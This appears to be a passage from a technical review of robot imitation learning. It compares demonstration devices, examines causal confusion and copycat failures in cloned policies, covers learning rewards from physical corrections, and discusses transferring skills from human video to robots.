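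These marks also depend on the robot and the teacher. In a study with 24 novices, *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations* (Praveena, Subramani and colleagues, 2019) found that physical guidance and teleoperation both gave slower, jerkier and less accurate movements than a bare hand or a pair of tongs fitted with sensors. The novices found the arm strenuous to push. In the study by Li and colleagues, the practised demonstrator produced smooth movements when physically guiding a different arm.

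Teleoperation devices also differ in which motions they suit. The results of *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) favoured a VR controller for pushing buttons and a 3D mouse for turning knobs. Zhou et al. (2026), in *Static Is Not Enough*, point out that earlier comparisons of VR controllers and 3D mice used almost only slow, stop-and-start tasks, so their rankings may not hold where timing and momentum matter.

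Differences between devices can carry over into the policy. In *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (2025), researchers used two controllers to teach a wheeled robot to open a drawer. The policy trained on data from one controller failed all five trials, while the policy trained on data from the other succeeded in four. The researchers suspect that the first controller's data lacked coordinated movement of the base and arm, but warn that the test was too small to be representative.

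### Hand-held grippers and leader arms

Two newer kinds of device feel similar to guiding a robot by hand. A leader arm is a copy of the robot's arm that the teacher moves while the robot follows joint by joint. It records commands directly, like other forms of teleoperation. A hand-held gripper lets the teacher do the task with no robot present, while a camera and a tracker record the view and the motion. The recording usually shows where the gripper went but includes no robot commands, a weakness it shares with recordings made by physically guiding a robot.

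Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FOMI*, built a gripper that works as both a stand-alone tool and a remote control. They trained a vision-language-action model (a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements) on 25 demonstrations per task from each mode. They ran each policy 22 times on each of four tasks that needed careful contact.

*Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (Surendran, Peri and Watkins, 2026) also used one device in both modes. The robot had to loop a rubber ring around pulleys, insert a pipe and fit a battery against a spring. *ModPack* (Citron, Zbizika and colleagues, 2026) compared leader arms with a separate hand-held system on a task that involved moving a box to a free shelf.

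| Comparison | Hand-held data | Teleoperated data |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, average of four tasks | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Surendran and colleagues, pulleys | 44.0% | 84.0% |
| Surendran and colleagues, pipe | 13.3% | 63.3% |
| Surendran and colleagues, battery | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| Citron and colleagues, box | 30% | 60% |

Policies trained on teleoperated data did better in every comparison, though the comparisons aren't equally convincing. The one by Shen and colleagues is the best controlled, with the same device, the same number of demonstrations and matched starting positions. But hand-held collection was about twice as fast, producing 17.8 successful demonstrations per ten minutes against 8.4 for teleoperation. In the half hour or so it takes to collect 25 teleoperated demonstrations, a person could have collected about 53 hand-held ones. A policy trained on 50 hand-held demonstrations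 reached 59.1%, still below the 70.5% reached with 25 teleoperated ones. With 100 hand-held demonstrations, which take just under an hour to collect, it reached 78.4%.

The box result is weaker. Citron and colleagues spent roughly equal time collecting 102 teleoperated demonstrations and 221 hand-held ones. The policy trained on the teleoperated demonstrations succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, against 6 of 20 for the one trained on the hand-held demonstrations. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 11% of the time. The teleoperated policy also received force readings from the robot's joints. Without those readings, a teleoperated policy that used all the cameras succeeded in 6 of 20 trials, and one that used only the head cameras succeeded in 11. Changing the policy's inputs therefore made about as much difference as changing the channel.

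Surendran and colleagues tested why teleoperation helps. Their system switches between one part trained on hand-held data and another trained on short teleoperated recordings of contact. It succeeded in 19 of 25 pulley trials. When they retrained the contact part on the same recordings, but with the positions the arm reached instead of the commands the teacher sent, the system succeeded in only 5 of 25. The teacher and the movements were the same in both versions, so the recorded commands explain the difference on this task.

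Increasing the number of hand-held demonstrations from 100 to 328 raised success on the pipe task only from 13.3% to 26.7%, whereas 120 teleoperated demonstrations gave 93.3%. A portable device can also be designed to record commands. *DexPort* (2026) describes a hand-held interface that is built around the robot's own hand and logs the commands that move it.

There is much less evidence of this kind for leader arms. In a study by Shen and colleagues, three novices completed 7.1 demonstrations per ten minutes with a leader arm and 3.4 with a VR controller. They picked up fragile chips without breaking them in 58 of 128 attempts with the leader arm and 2 of 94 with the VR controller. The researchers trained no policies on these demonstrations, so the results show only that the leader arm was easier to use.

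### Mixing physically guided and teleoperated data

Physical guidance gives consistent commands and teleoperation gives more varied positions, so Li and colleagues combined a small number of physically guided demonstrations with a larger number from the VR controller. They left out the sanitizer task because its replayed data were very poor. The mixed datasets had more state diversity than those from any single channel, and the researchers report 20% higher success on average than with single-channel data.

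The closest comparison, on the glass task, is much less impressive. The policy trained on 100 mixed demonstrations succeeded in 15 of 20 trials (75%), and the one trained on 100 physically guided demonstrations succeeded in 14 (70%). The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 53% to 89% and from 48% to 85%, so the test can't show which policy was better. Mixing may still be worthwhile because it spares the teacher much of the physical work, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a substantial drop in success rate.

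Mixing the two kinds of data can also make a policy worse. Surendran and colleagues trained a single policy on their hand-held recordings and the short teleoperated ones. It succeeded in none of the pulley or battery trials and in 6.7% of the pipe trials, worse than a policy trained on the hand-held data alone. This is probably because actions were defined differently in the two sources. In the hand-held data, an action was the position the gripper had reached, while in the teleoperated data it was the target the teacher had commanded. During contact these can be centimetres apart. Li and colleagues avoided most of this conflict because replay had already turned their physically guided recordings into commands.

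Physical guidance is a good choice for movements through free space if the teacher can safely reach the arm and the dataset is small. Pressing and inserting need teleoperation, or physical guidance with a force sensor that the teacher's grip doesn't disturb. A larger project can record most of the task with hand-held grippers and teleoperate only the moments of contact, if the training keeps positions separate from commands.

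### Whether the device changes what the robot aims for

Better data led to better movements in these experiments, but none of the policy comparisons by Li, Shen, Surendran, Citron and their colleagues included a cue-conflict test, so they don't show whether a robot learns different goals from physical guidance than from teleoperation.

Good performance can depend on the specific equipment. The teleoperated policy that inserted the pipe in 93.3% of trials succeeded in only 1 of 10 on a second robot of the same model, though it had succeeded in all ten from the same starting position on the first. Surendran and colleagues attribute the drop to small differences in calibration and control. In contrast, a policy that Shen and colleagues trained on 25 hand-held demonstrations opened a pouch in 68.2% of trials on a different make of arm with the same gripper and camera. The tasks differ too much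 for a direct comparison, but it is plausible that commands recorded on one robot fit that robot especially closely.

The device can also affect which features guide the teacher's actions. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 novices to teleoperate a simulated robot hand to put a mug into a box. One group saw the hand's real shape. Another saw dots in place of the hand, with highlighted dots on the thumb and index finger that grew brighter near the mug. The group that saw dots completed 441 of 600 attempts, against 320 for the group that saw the real shape.

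Whether those extra successes helped the policy depended on its input. Demonstrations from the highlighted view gave the worst result of the three novice groups, 46.3%, when the policy received a three-dimensional scan of the scene and the robot's joint readings. The same demonstrations gave the best result, 57.3%, when it received the positions of the dots and two points on the mug. The two policies also processed their inputs differently, and each group had only six people. Still, the result fits a simple explanation. If teachers rely on information the policy lacks, their actions look less consistent in the policy's training data than they really are, and the policy may have to rely on whatever else in its input correlates with those actions.

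A portable device may matter simply because people can use it in many places. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) had several people collect demonstrations with hand-held grippers at different sites, with varied lighting, backgrounds and table surfaces, but collected the teleoperated demonstrations on one robot in the room later used for testing. Differences between the resulting policies could therefore come from the device or from the variety of places. That variety is still a practical advantage of hand-held collection, because a policy can't rely on a background that changes from one demonstration to the next.

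## Finding spurious cues in demonstrations and physical corrections

Cues created by the teacher's own actions appear in every room, so recording in many rooms does not remove them. Some demonstrations also depend on things the teacher could see or feel but the robot could not. Physical corrections, where a person pushes a robot that is already moving, are ambiguous in other ways.

### The brake light that predicts braking

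de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrated the first problem with two driving policies cloned from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both policies reproduce the recorded actions closely, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. This is causal confusion: the policy treats a spurious cue as a cause of the teacher's actions.

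Training favours the wrong rule because it matches the driver on almost every recorded frame. Suppose 1,000 frames contain ten stops of 20 frames each, and the light lags one frame behind the brake. "Brake when the light is on" is then wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver 98% of the time. When the policy drives by this rule, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never brakes.

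de Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, with synthetic demonstrations. They trained identical networks with and without information about the previous action, which in the games was a small number printed on the screen. Without it, scores approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, the policies needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted held-out demonstrations (recordings kept back from training) better and played worse.

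They found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with driving in a video game. A policy that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied widely.

To remedy this, they tested which inputs matter. They trained one network to act under any mask, where a mask hides some of the input variables. They then either ran the policy under different masks and compared the total rewards, or asked an expert what to do in situations where the policy's actions differed most between masks. They used regression on the results to estimate how much each variable helped, because 30 variables allow about a billion masks, too many to test individually.

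In the two control tasks, running the policies identified the right variables within tens of episodes. Expert queries also worked there but failed in the Atari games. The method also needs inputs in which causes and cues are separate variables. When the researchers mixed the three inputs of one task together, the results got worse. Images don't come separated this way, so the researchers first had to compress each game frame into 30 or 50 numbers.

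### Missing causes and compounding errors

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, disputed the diagnosis. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the learner's input included everything that had influenced the expert, so plain cloning would find the right rule with enough data covering every situation. Spencer and colleagues blamed feedback instead. When a policy brakes by mistake, its next input contains evidence of braking, so it brakes again and moves into situations that the recordings never covered.

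Such errors can grow quickly. If a cloned policy errs on a share $\epsilon$ of recorded steps and the task lasts $T$ steps, the worst-case number of mistakes is proportional to $T^2\epsilon$. At a 1% error rate over 100 steps, that bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step. DAgger, an interactive method, runs the learner's policy, has the expert label the situations it reaches, and trains on those labels. This lowers the bound to the order of $T\epsilon$, or about one mistake in this example if each error affects only the step where it occurs.

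The dispute affects which data to collect. DAgger and demonstrations of recovery from mistakes should help if the recordings contain the true cause. If the recordings lack it, more of the same kind may only strengthen the policy's reliance on the spurious cue.

Varying how demonstrations start, which a designer can usually control, is an easier experiment than querying an expert. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm that uses varied starting states to identify inputs to mask, without a reward or further questions to the expert. Under their assumptions, it never masks an input that influences the expert. They demonstrated it on two simple control tasks, and it too needs inputs that are already separated into variables.

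### Copying the previous action

A policy can roughly infer its last command even without an indicator light, because two successive camera frames show how the arm is moving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies policies that use this information to repeat their last action. Its example is a car waiting at a red light. A rule that repeats the last action is wrong only once in the recording, when the light turns green and the driver sets off, but a car that follows the rule stays stopped indefinitely.

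The researchers cloned experts in six simulated tasks, such as walking and hopping. They hid the velocities so that a policy would benefit from using two frames. They then used a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks, and in the hopping task the clone's prediction error was one-eighth of the expert's. One walker kept repeating its right knee motion until it fell, and some running agents never started running.

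The second frame still improved performance in five of the six tasks, so removing the history isn't a good remedy. Wen and colleagues instead trained the network to discard information about the previous action unless the current action also revealed it. In the hopping task, one version of this method raised the reward from 293 to 683, although its error on held-out demonstrations was about eleven times larger. A designer who chose between the two policies by prediction error would have picked the worse one. The full method reached 1,086, well below the expert's 1,780, and the gains on image inputs were not yet significant.

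Copying the previous command works well in training when commands change rarely and the policy can recover the previous one. The recording channel affects how often they change. At ten frames per second, the average cable demonstration in the replay study by Vanc and colleagues would last 653 frames by joystick and 240 by physical guidance. If each contained ten command changes, repeating the previous command would be wrong in about 1.5% of the joystick frames and 4.2% of the physical guidance frames.

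Slow teleoperation therefore plausibly encourages more copying, but this is an inference. The segmented joystick paths may also contain more changes of command, which would reduce the difference. Pauses are a more obvious risk, because an operator who stops to judge the next step records many frames in which the right action is to stay still, and a policy that copies may stop there permanently.

### When the teacher knows more than the robot

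A person standing beside a robot may see a handle that a box hides from the robot's camera. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem to a choice among five options, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one, but the learner only gets feedback after each choice, and the feedback is sometimes wrong. In many versions of this problem, the cloned policy picked an option at random and repeated it, so it was right in only a fifth of episodes even after 2,000 steps.

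The policy repeats itself because it treats its own guess as if the expert had made it. Suppose the expert chooses correctly 90% of the time and the feedback is correct 70% of the time. An expert's choice then favours that option over each alternative by 0.9 to 0.025, a factor of 36. Feedback that the option is wrong reduces this by a factor of only 2.3. After one wrong guess and accurate feedback that it was wrong, the policy still assigns the guess about 15 times the probability of any alternative. Repeating the guess strengthens the error. If the policy did not count its own choices as evidence, it would correctly rate the guess as less likely than each alternative.

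Training on the learner's own attempts can fix this if later observations reveal what the expert knew. In a simulated running task, the expert knew the target speed, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. When the learner could also see the last five steps, performance dropped sharply with cloning but not with DAgger, which trains on the learner's own attempts.

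Outside forces are another kind of hidden influence. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot flying a small drone in a steady wind. The wind pushes the drone to the left and keeps it heading left, so a policy trained on the data can learn to turn further left whenever the drone is on the left. Shared control has the same structure, because software adjusts the operator's commands and the log stores the adjusted ones. The paper's remedy is to predict the drone's current position from an earlier one, which the latest gust could not have affected, and then fit the actions to that prediction. This did better than cloning in simulation.

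Which channels are most exposed to hidden information is again mostly a matter of inference:

- In physical guidance, the teacher sees the whole scene and also feels contact and joint limits, none of which the camera records directly.
- With a hand-held gripper, the teacher looks around freely while a camera on the gripper may see only a small area.
- In teleoperation, the gap depends on the operator's view. Someone who watches the robot directly may use information that its cameras lack, while someone who works only from those cameras has much less to hide.

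Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the benefit of an improved operator display depended on what the policy received as input. Restricting the operator's view can make demonstrations clumsier, so adding a camera or a force sensor may be better.

### Turning a push into a reward

Corrections start from something the robot is already doing. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat a push as evidence that the robot's reward is wrong. Their robot scores a path by a weighted sum of known features, such as the cup's height above the table, and plans the path with the highest score. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the rest of the planned path $\xi_R$ smoothly in the direction of the push. The result, $\xi_H$, is its estimate of the path the person wanted. It then updates the weights $w$ by

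$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the feature totals along a path and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The robot replans with the new weights and carries on. This lets the lesson extend beyond the place where the person pushed. As Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a robot that someone has corrected to stay close to one table will also stay closer to the next.

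Ten people with technical backgrounds compared this robot with one that gave way to a push and then returned to its old path. They physically corrected each robot to keep a cup upright, keep it near the table, or keep it away from a laptop. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force and spent less time in contact, and the robot followed the desired path more closely. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of the task at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, but found it no more predictable. In each task, the robot considered only its speed and the one feature that needed correcting, so the study barely tested whether it could identify which feature a person meant to correct.

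### When one push changes two features

Suppose the robot carries a cup an average of 50 cm above the table and 60 cm from the person. The person wants it lower and pushes the arm down. The push also moves the arm away from their body, so the corrected path averages 30 cm high and 70 cm away. In metres, the height has changed by −0.2 and the distance by +0.1. Starting with both weights at 0 and using $\alpha = 5$, the update sets the height weight to −1 and the distance weight to +0.5.

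The robot now has to choose between two new paths:

| Path | Height | Distance | Score if both weights change | Score if only height changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 m | 0.6 m | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| High | 0.4 m | 0.9 m | 0.05 | −0.40 |

Updating both weights makes it pick the higher path, the opposite of what the person asked for, while updating only the height weight makes it pick the lower one.

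Bajcsy and colleagues therefore proposed that, after each push, the robot update only the weight of the feature that the person most likely meant to change. CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, describes this work in its announcement *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). In the user study, people taught the robot better with this method than when every push updated all the features.

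The robot can still choose the wrong feature. Suppose it picks whichever feature changed most relative to its usual range. If height usually varies by 1 metre and distance by 0.4 metres, the example's changes of 0.2 and 0.1 metres are 20% and 25% of those ranges, so the robot wrongly picks distance. Another push that mainly changes height can help the robot tell which feature the person meant, as can a few words from the person. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines pushes with words.

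A correction can also lead a learner to infer too much about the action it replaced. In a simulation in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot had to avoid breaking vases. After a correction, the robot treated every other action in that situation as unacceptable. Unless the person also rated the severity, the robot gave each of those actions the highest penalty, even for the milder mistake of breaking a vase on a carpet.

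### When the robot lacks the right feature

Suppose the person pushes the cup sideways because it is passing over a laptop, but the robot's only features are height and distance from the person. Any small change in those features will look like the reason for the push. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this. As Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, such methods estimate which of the available objectives is correct but don't allow for all of them being wrong.

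The learner can use the size of the push to check. If a hard sideways push lowers the cup by only 2 cm, a gentle downward push would have done the same, so someone who cared only about height is unlikely to have chosen the hard one. No set of weights in the choice model explains the push well, so the best-fitting rationality coefficient is low, and the learner should change its weights very little.

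A low coefficient could also mean that the person is clumsy. Clumsy pushes should vary in direction, while a missing feature should produce similar pushes in similar places, such as above every laptop.

The same check applies to demonstrations, where a missing feature appears as a detour that no set of weights makes worthwhile. The problem is probably easier to notice in a demonstration, which provides a whole path to compare with the alternatives. A push is brief and strenuous, so clumsiness is a more likely explanation for an odd one. But a push happens at the moment of disagreement, when the robot can still ask what is missing. The person can then teach the new feature directly, for example by guiding the arm from above the laptop to places farther away.

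A feature can fit the demonstrations and still be too narrow. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, describe a person who steers a coffee cup around a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. Their system gives a language model the demonstrations and ordinary paths through the same scenes, and prompts it to describe the intention that explains the difference. The system then uses that description to match new objects to familiar ones. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or name. The result depends on the language model describing the intention correctly.

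### Evidence from recent policies

Newer policies are much larger than those of 2019, but they can still learn from spurious cues. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) attributes this to differences in how easily a network learns each feature. A network may rely on a background texture because it is easier to learn than an object's shape, even if the shape better predicts the right action. If $u$ is the true cause and $v$ the cue, a sound policy's action $a$ should satisfy $P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$, so changing only the cue should not change the action.

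*CUPID* (2025) reports a test in which a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each appeared more often with a particular background colour. The test used only the white background, which had mostly appeared with the horizontal pull. The researchers estimated how each demonstration affected the policy's success and removed half of them, particularly horizontal pulls in front of white. The retrained policy succeeded in 84% of trials. A rival method that compared failed and successful attempts attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was the feature the robot should have used.

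Hidden influences also remain a problem. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated robots in mazes where an unseen wind affected both the robot and its compass. The compass looked useful because the robot could not sense its own orientation, but the relation between the compass reading and the expert's turns changed with the wind. Standard imitation methods that used every input almost always failed. Methods that left out the compass and added practice in the simulator reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average.

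Leaving out the compass was not enough on longer routes. Cloning without it reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze but 71% in a large one, where small errors carried the robot off course. The task therefore had both problems that de Haan, Spencer and their colleagues had argued over. Choosing the inputs also required a diagram of which variables influence which, and a designer may not have one for a kitchen.

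Another approach also records the person's gaze. *GABRIL* (2025) uses it during training to steer the policy towards what the person looked at. This could help to separate a box from its background, but probably not its size from its colour, because both are in the same place. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that the camera view can even override the commanded task in these models.

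### Signs in the logs and on the robot

Low error on recorded data but poor behaviour on the robot is a warning sign of both causal confusion and copying. A badly calibrated arm would produce the same pattern, so more specific checks are needed to narrow down the cause. To check for hidden information, a designer can show someone only the policy's inputs and ask for the next action. If that person can't choose but the original teacher could, the recording is probably missing information the teacher used.

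*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that methods that learn from corrections usually assume people push only when the robot's objective is clearly wrong, and can tell when a push is necessary. But a few pushes may reflect worry about an unfamiliar motion, so a consistent pattern is better evidence that the objective is wrong. Some of the signs below come from the experiments above, and others follow from the mechanisms.

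| Failure | In logged data | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion | Editing only the cue in a recorded image changes the policy's action | The robot does better when the designer masks an input |
| Copying | Repeating the last command predicts nearly every action | The robot's actions are more predictable than the teacher's, and it freezes or fails to switch |
| Hidden information | Nearly identical inputs go with different actions | The robot commits to a guess and repeats it after failing |
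| Unintended feature change | Most pushes change several features together | A correction fixes one behaviour and alters another |
| Missing feature | Hard pushes barely change any known feature | People keep making the same correction in similar places |

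## Teaching robots from video of people

Apart from hand-held grippers, every device described so far records a robot's own arm. Video of people needs no robot, so it can cover many more kitchens, objects and tasks than teleoperation. But the learner has to infer what a body different from the one in the video should do. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as the "embodiment gap" between a model, representation or dataset that different bodies can share and the actions one particular robot can carry out.

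The footage shows what happened to the objects, but it contains no robot commands and no direct record of force. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* points out that the view from a head-mounted camera shifts whenever the person turns their head, and that the point of contact often disappears from sight. Software can estimate the hand's movements from the images, but Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* that the inferred actions differ from robot actions in both form and meaning.

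### From footage to training data

The most direct method treats the hand as a gripper. *X-Diffusion* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) locates the fingertips with two cameras and takes the midpoint between thumb and index finger as the gripper's position. The distance between the two fingertips determines whether the gripper should be open or closed. The result has the same format as a teleoperated demonstration, so behavioural cloning can use it.

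Errors in hand tracking become errors in the actions a policy learns from. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested policies trained on both robot demonstrations and 28 hours of cooking videos. Across six tasks, the policies succeeded in 41.5% of trials when several cameras had tracked the hands, but in only 24.7% when a single camera had.

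Other methods learn something more general from the video and learn the robot's commands from robot data. LAPA, a system that Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe, compresses the change between two frames into a code. A model learns to predict that code, and engineers later replace the model's last part with one that outputs robot commands. Anything that changes between the frames can end up in the code, so a turn of the head may be encoded as part of the action. *Robotizing Human Videos with Physically Consistent Interactions* (2026) trains the part of a policy that processes images by having it predict, from edited footage, where the robot will move within the picture. Video can also supply a reward, such as a score for how closely an object's movement matches the recording.

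Co-training, which is now common, trains one policy on human and robot recordings together.

### Treating a person as another robot

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of co-training in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model already trained on data from many robots. People wearing a head camera and two wrist cameras then repeated each task, keeping their hands in view, for a total of 14 hours.

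Software tracked the hands, and the researchers used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to define a pose comparable to a gripper's. An action was a movement relative to the current pose, for both hands and grippers. The researchers didn't estimate how far the hand was open, so the model learned when to close the gripper only from robot data. They also labelled each short step in words, and the model learned to predict both the next step and the movement. The training mix was half human data for the new task and half robot data from the most similar task.

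Each of the four tests included something that only the human data had shown:

| Test | Shown in robot data | Shown only in human data | Score without human data | Score with human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | Tidying in other homes | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | Tidying in other homes | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Rubbish and dinnerware | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
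| Eggs | Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The researchers describe this as nearly doubling performance. Scores did nearly double for the spice rack and the dresser, but the average across all four tasks rose from about 42% to 66%, a relative increase of a little over half. Each score comes from 20 to 40 trials.

The egg test is the most informative about intention. Random placement would put about half the eggs in the right carton, so the robot without human data did little better than chance. The robot trained with human footage learned a rule that no robot recording contained. But the scoring always required white eggs on the left, so the test doesn't show whether the robot would keep the colours apart if the left-hand carton already held brown eggs. People had filmed the same rooms used in the spice rack and dresser tests, so those tests don't show how the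 robot would do in a room that nobody had filmed.

The benefit of human footage depended on how varied the model's earlier robot training was. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models pretrained on between 0% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in their robot data. Human footage gave no benefit at 0% or 25%, and on the dresser it may have done some harm up to 50%. The gains were large at 75% and 100%, and grew further when pretraining included other kinds of robot. On egg sorting, more varied pretraining alone soon stopped improving results, but it greatly increased how much the model learned from the human footage.

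To find out why, the researchers used t-SNE to plot the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings in two dimensions. Without robot pretraining, the two kinds of recording formed separate clusters, which increasingly overlapped as pretraining became more varied. This fits the idea that a model with broad experience represents a task similarly whether a human or a robot performs it. However, t-SNE can distort distances, and the overlap could accompany better transfer without causing it.

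Human data helped the model both choose the next step and carry it out. When only the step-choosing part was trained on human data, the robot sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by taking a bottle that was already on the tray. When only the movement part was trained on it, the model kept choosing to pick up a bottle as the next step long after the robot had done so.

### When the hand reveals the task

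Plain co-training did much worse in *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026), even though that study also started from a robot-pretrained model. In its object test, the robot data covered moving a bottle, a cup, a doll and a snack, and the human video added a box, a ball and a towel. In its skill test, the robot data contained only pick-and-place tasks, and the human video showed people opening and closing an air fryer. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with partial credit such as 30 for reaching the object and 60 for grasping it.

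Training on the human footage alone gave scores of 29.1 for objects and 29.0 for skills. Adding robot data lowered them to 8.0 and 0. One policy trained on both made a pick-and-place movement in front of the air fryer instead of opening it.

The skill data may explain this, because every image of a robot hand came from a pick-and-place task and every image of a human hand came from an opening or closing task. The type of hand was therefore a spurious cue that perfectly predicted the task. In plain co-training, the policy also received a label identifying the body. The body is always the robot's at test time, so a policy that relies on this cue will pick and place regardless of the instruction.

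Park and colleagues built a system called H2RB to bring the two bodies closer together. For the images, a small added network adjusts the model's features so that they reveal the positions of the wrist and fingertips, whether the hand is human or robotic. For the actions, a shared encoder compresses short movements into codes, and separate human and robot decoders turn the codes back into movements. Another part of the training pulls the average human and robot codes together. The researchers tested these parts step by step:

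| Version | Object transfer | Skill transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same hand-and-wrist action format for both bodies | 27.2 | 0.0 |
| Plus image features tied to hand positions | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| Plus shared action codes and separate decoders | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| Plus pulling the codes together | 51.8 | 62.7 |

Tying the image features to hand positions helped with new objects, where the robot could reuse a familiar movement. The robot performed the new skill only with the shared codes. Feeding the instruction back in throughout the network raised the skill score further, to 83.3, as one would expect if the policy had been relying on the body to identify the task.

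Partial credit makes these results look better than they are. The full system completed the object task in only 11 of 90 trials and the skill task in 9 of 30. Each score comes from only one trained policy.

### A pace nobody asked for

H2RB uses its human decoder to control the robot, and the robot moved at closer to human speed. Its wrist averaged 7.36 centimetres per second when opening and closing the air fryer. A policy trained on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of the same tasks averaged 2.52 centimetres per second, with a similar task score (65.3 against 62.7).

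A person opens an air fryer at a pace that suits their own arm, while a teleoperator slows down to cope with the controls. Nobody specified either speed, but both enter the data as if they were part of the task. The faster one is welcome for an air fryer but could be dangerous when the robot is carrying a full cup.

Park and colleagues credit the separate decoders with preserving the human timing, but they trained the two policies separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the decoder's effect. They also calculated speed from the wrist positions the policies predicted in successful trials. Running one policy with each decoder and comparing speeds would be a more direct test. Switching decoders would be a poor way to slow the robot down, because it cut the score on the object task from 51.8 to 32.7. A designer who cares about pace can instead retime the human movements before training.

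### Copying the hand, the effect or the goal

Animal researchers distinguish imitation, in which an animal copies a demonstrator's actions, from emulation, in which it copies the results of those actions. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) recounts an experiment in which chimpanzees watched a person use a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees couldn't see which tool movements mattered, and they reproduced all of them.

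A robot can similarly follow the hand's path, reproduce what happened to the object, or pursue the person's goal. These readings agree as long as the scene matches the video. Suppose the large box stood on the left in the video, and the person moved it to a shelf to clear the table. Two changes to the scene separate the readings:

| Reading | If the boxes swap places | If that part of the shelf is full | Design choice that favours it |
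|---|---|---|---|
| Hand path | Takes the small box | Pushes into whatever is there | Using hand positions as action labels |
| Effect on the object | Takes the large box | Tries to put it in the same spot | Rewarding matching object motion |
| Goal | Takes the large box | Puts it somewhere else | Labelling the purpose, and showing several ways to achieve it |

Many systems fall between these readings. *OKAMI* (2024) transfers a person's movements to a humanoid robot but adjusts them to the objects' positions. It would handle the swapped boxes better than a system that replays a fixed path, but it works poorly when an object's shape changes a lot.

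*Learning Prehensile Dexterity by Imitating and Emulating State-only Observations* (2024) reports that a robot hand learned significantly better when rewarded for reproducing the object's motion than when rewarded for reproducing the demonstrator's hand motion. The object-motion reward lets the robot adjust its grip and force until the object moves as it did in the demonstration. However, it still rewards matching the object's whole path, even if the person cared only about where the object ended up.

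Pace and colleagues varied how closely their policy copies the path of a person's hand. The policy learns by removing random noise from movements. A movement with little noise still shows details such as fingers sliding under a plate, which a two-jawed gripper can't do, but adding more noise leaves only the movement's general course. They trained a classifier to tell noisy human movements from noisy robot ones, and used each human movement only at noise levels where the classifier gave it at least a 50% chance of being a robot's. The policy therefore learns fine detail from a human grasp from above, which the robot can copy, but gets only rough guidance from a sideways grasp.

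With five robot demonstrations and 100 human ones per task, this method improved average success by 16% over both plain co-training and filtering the data by hand, in a test of five tasks with ten trials each. The classifier would also label an unusually fast movement as human, so this method probably transfers less of a person's pace than H2RB does. But it filters out whatever looks unlike the robot data, whether or not it mattered to the person.

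### Visual differences between hands and grippers

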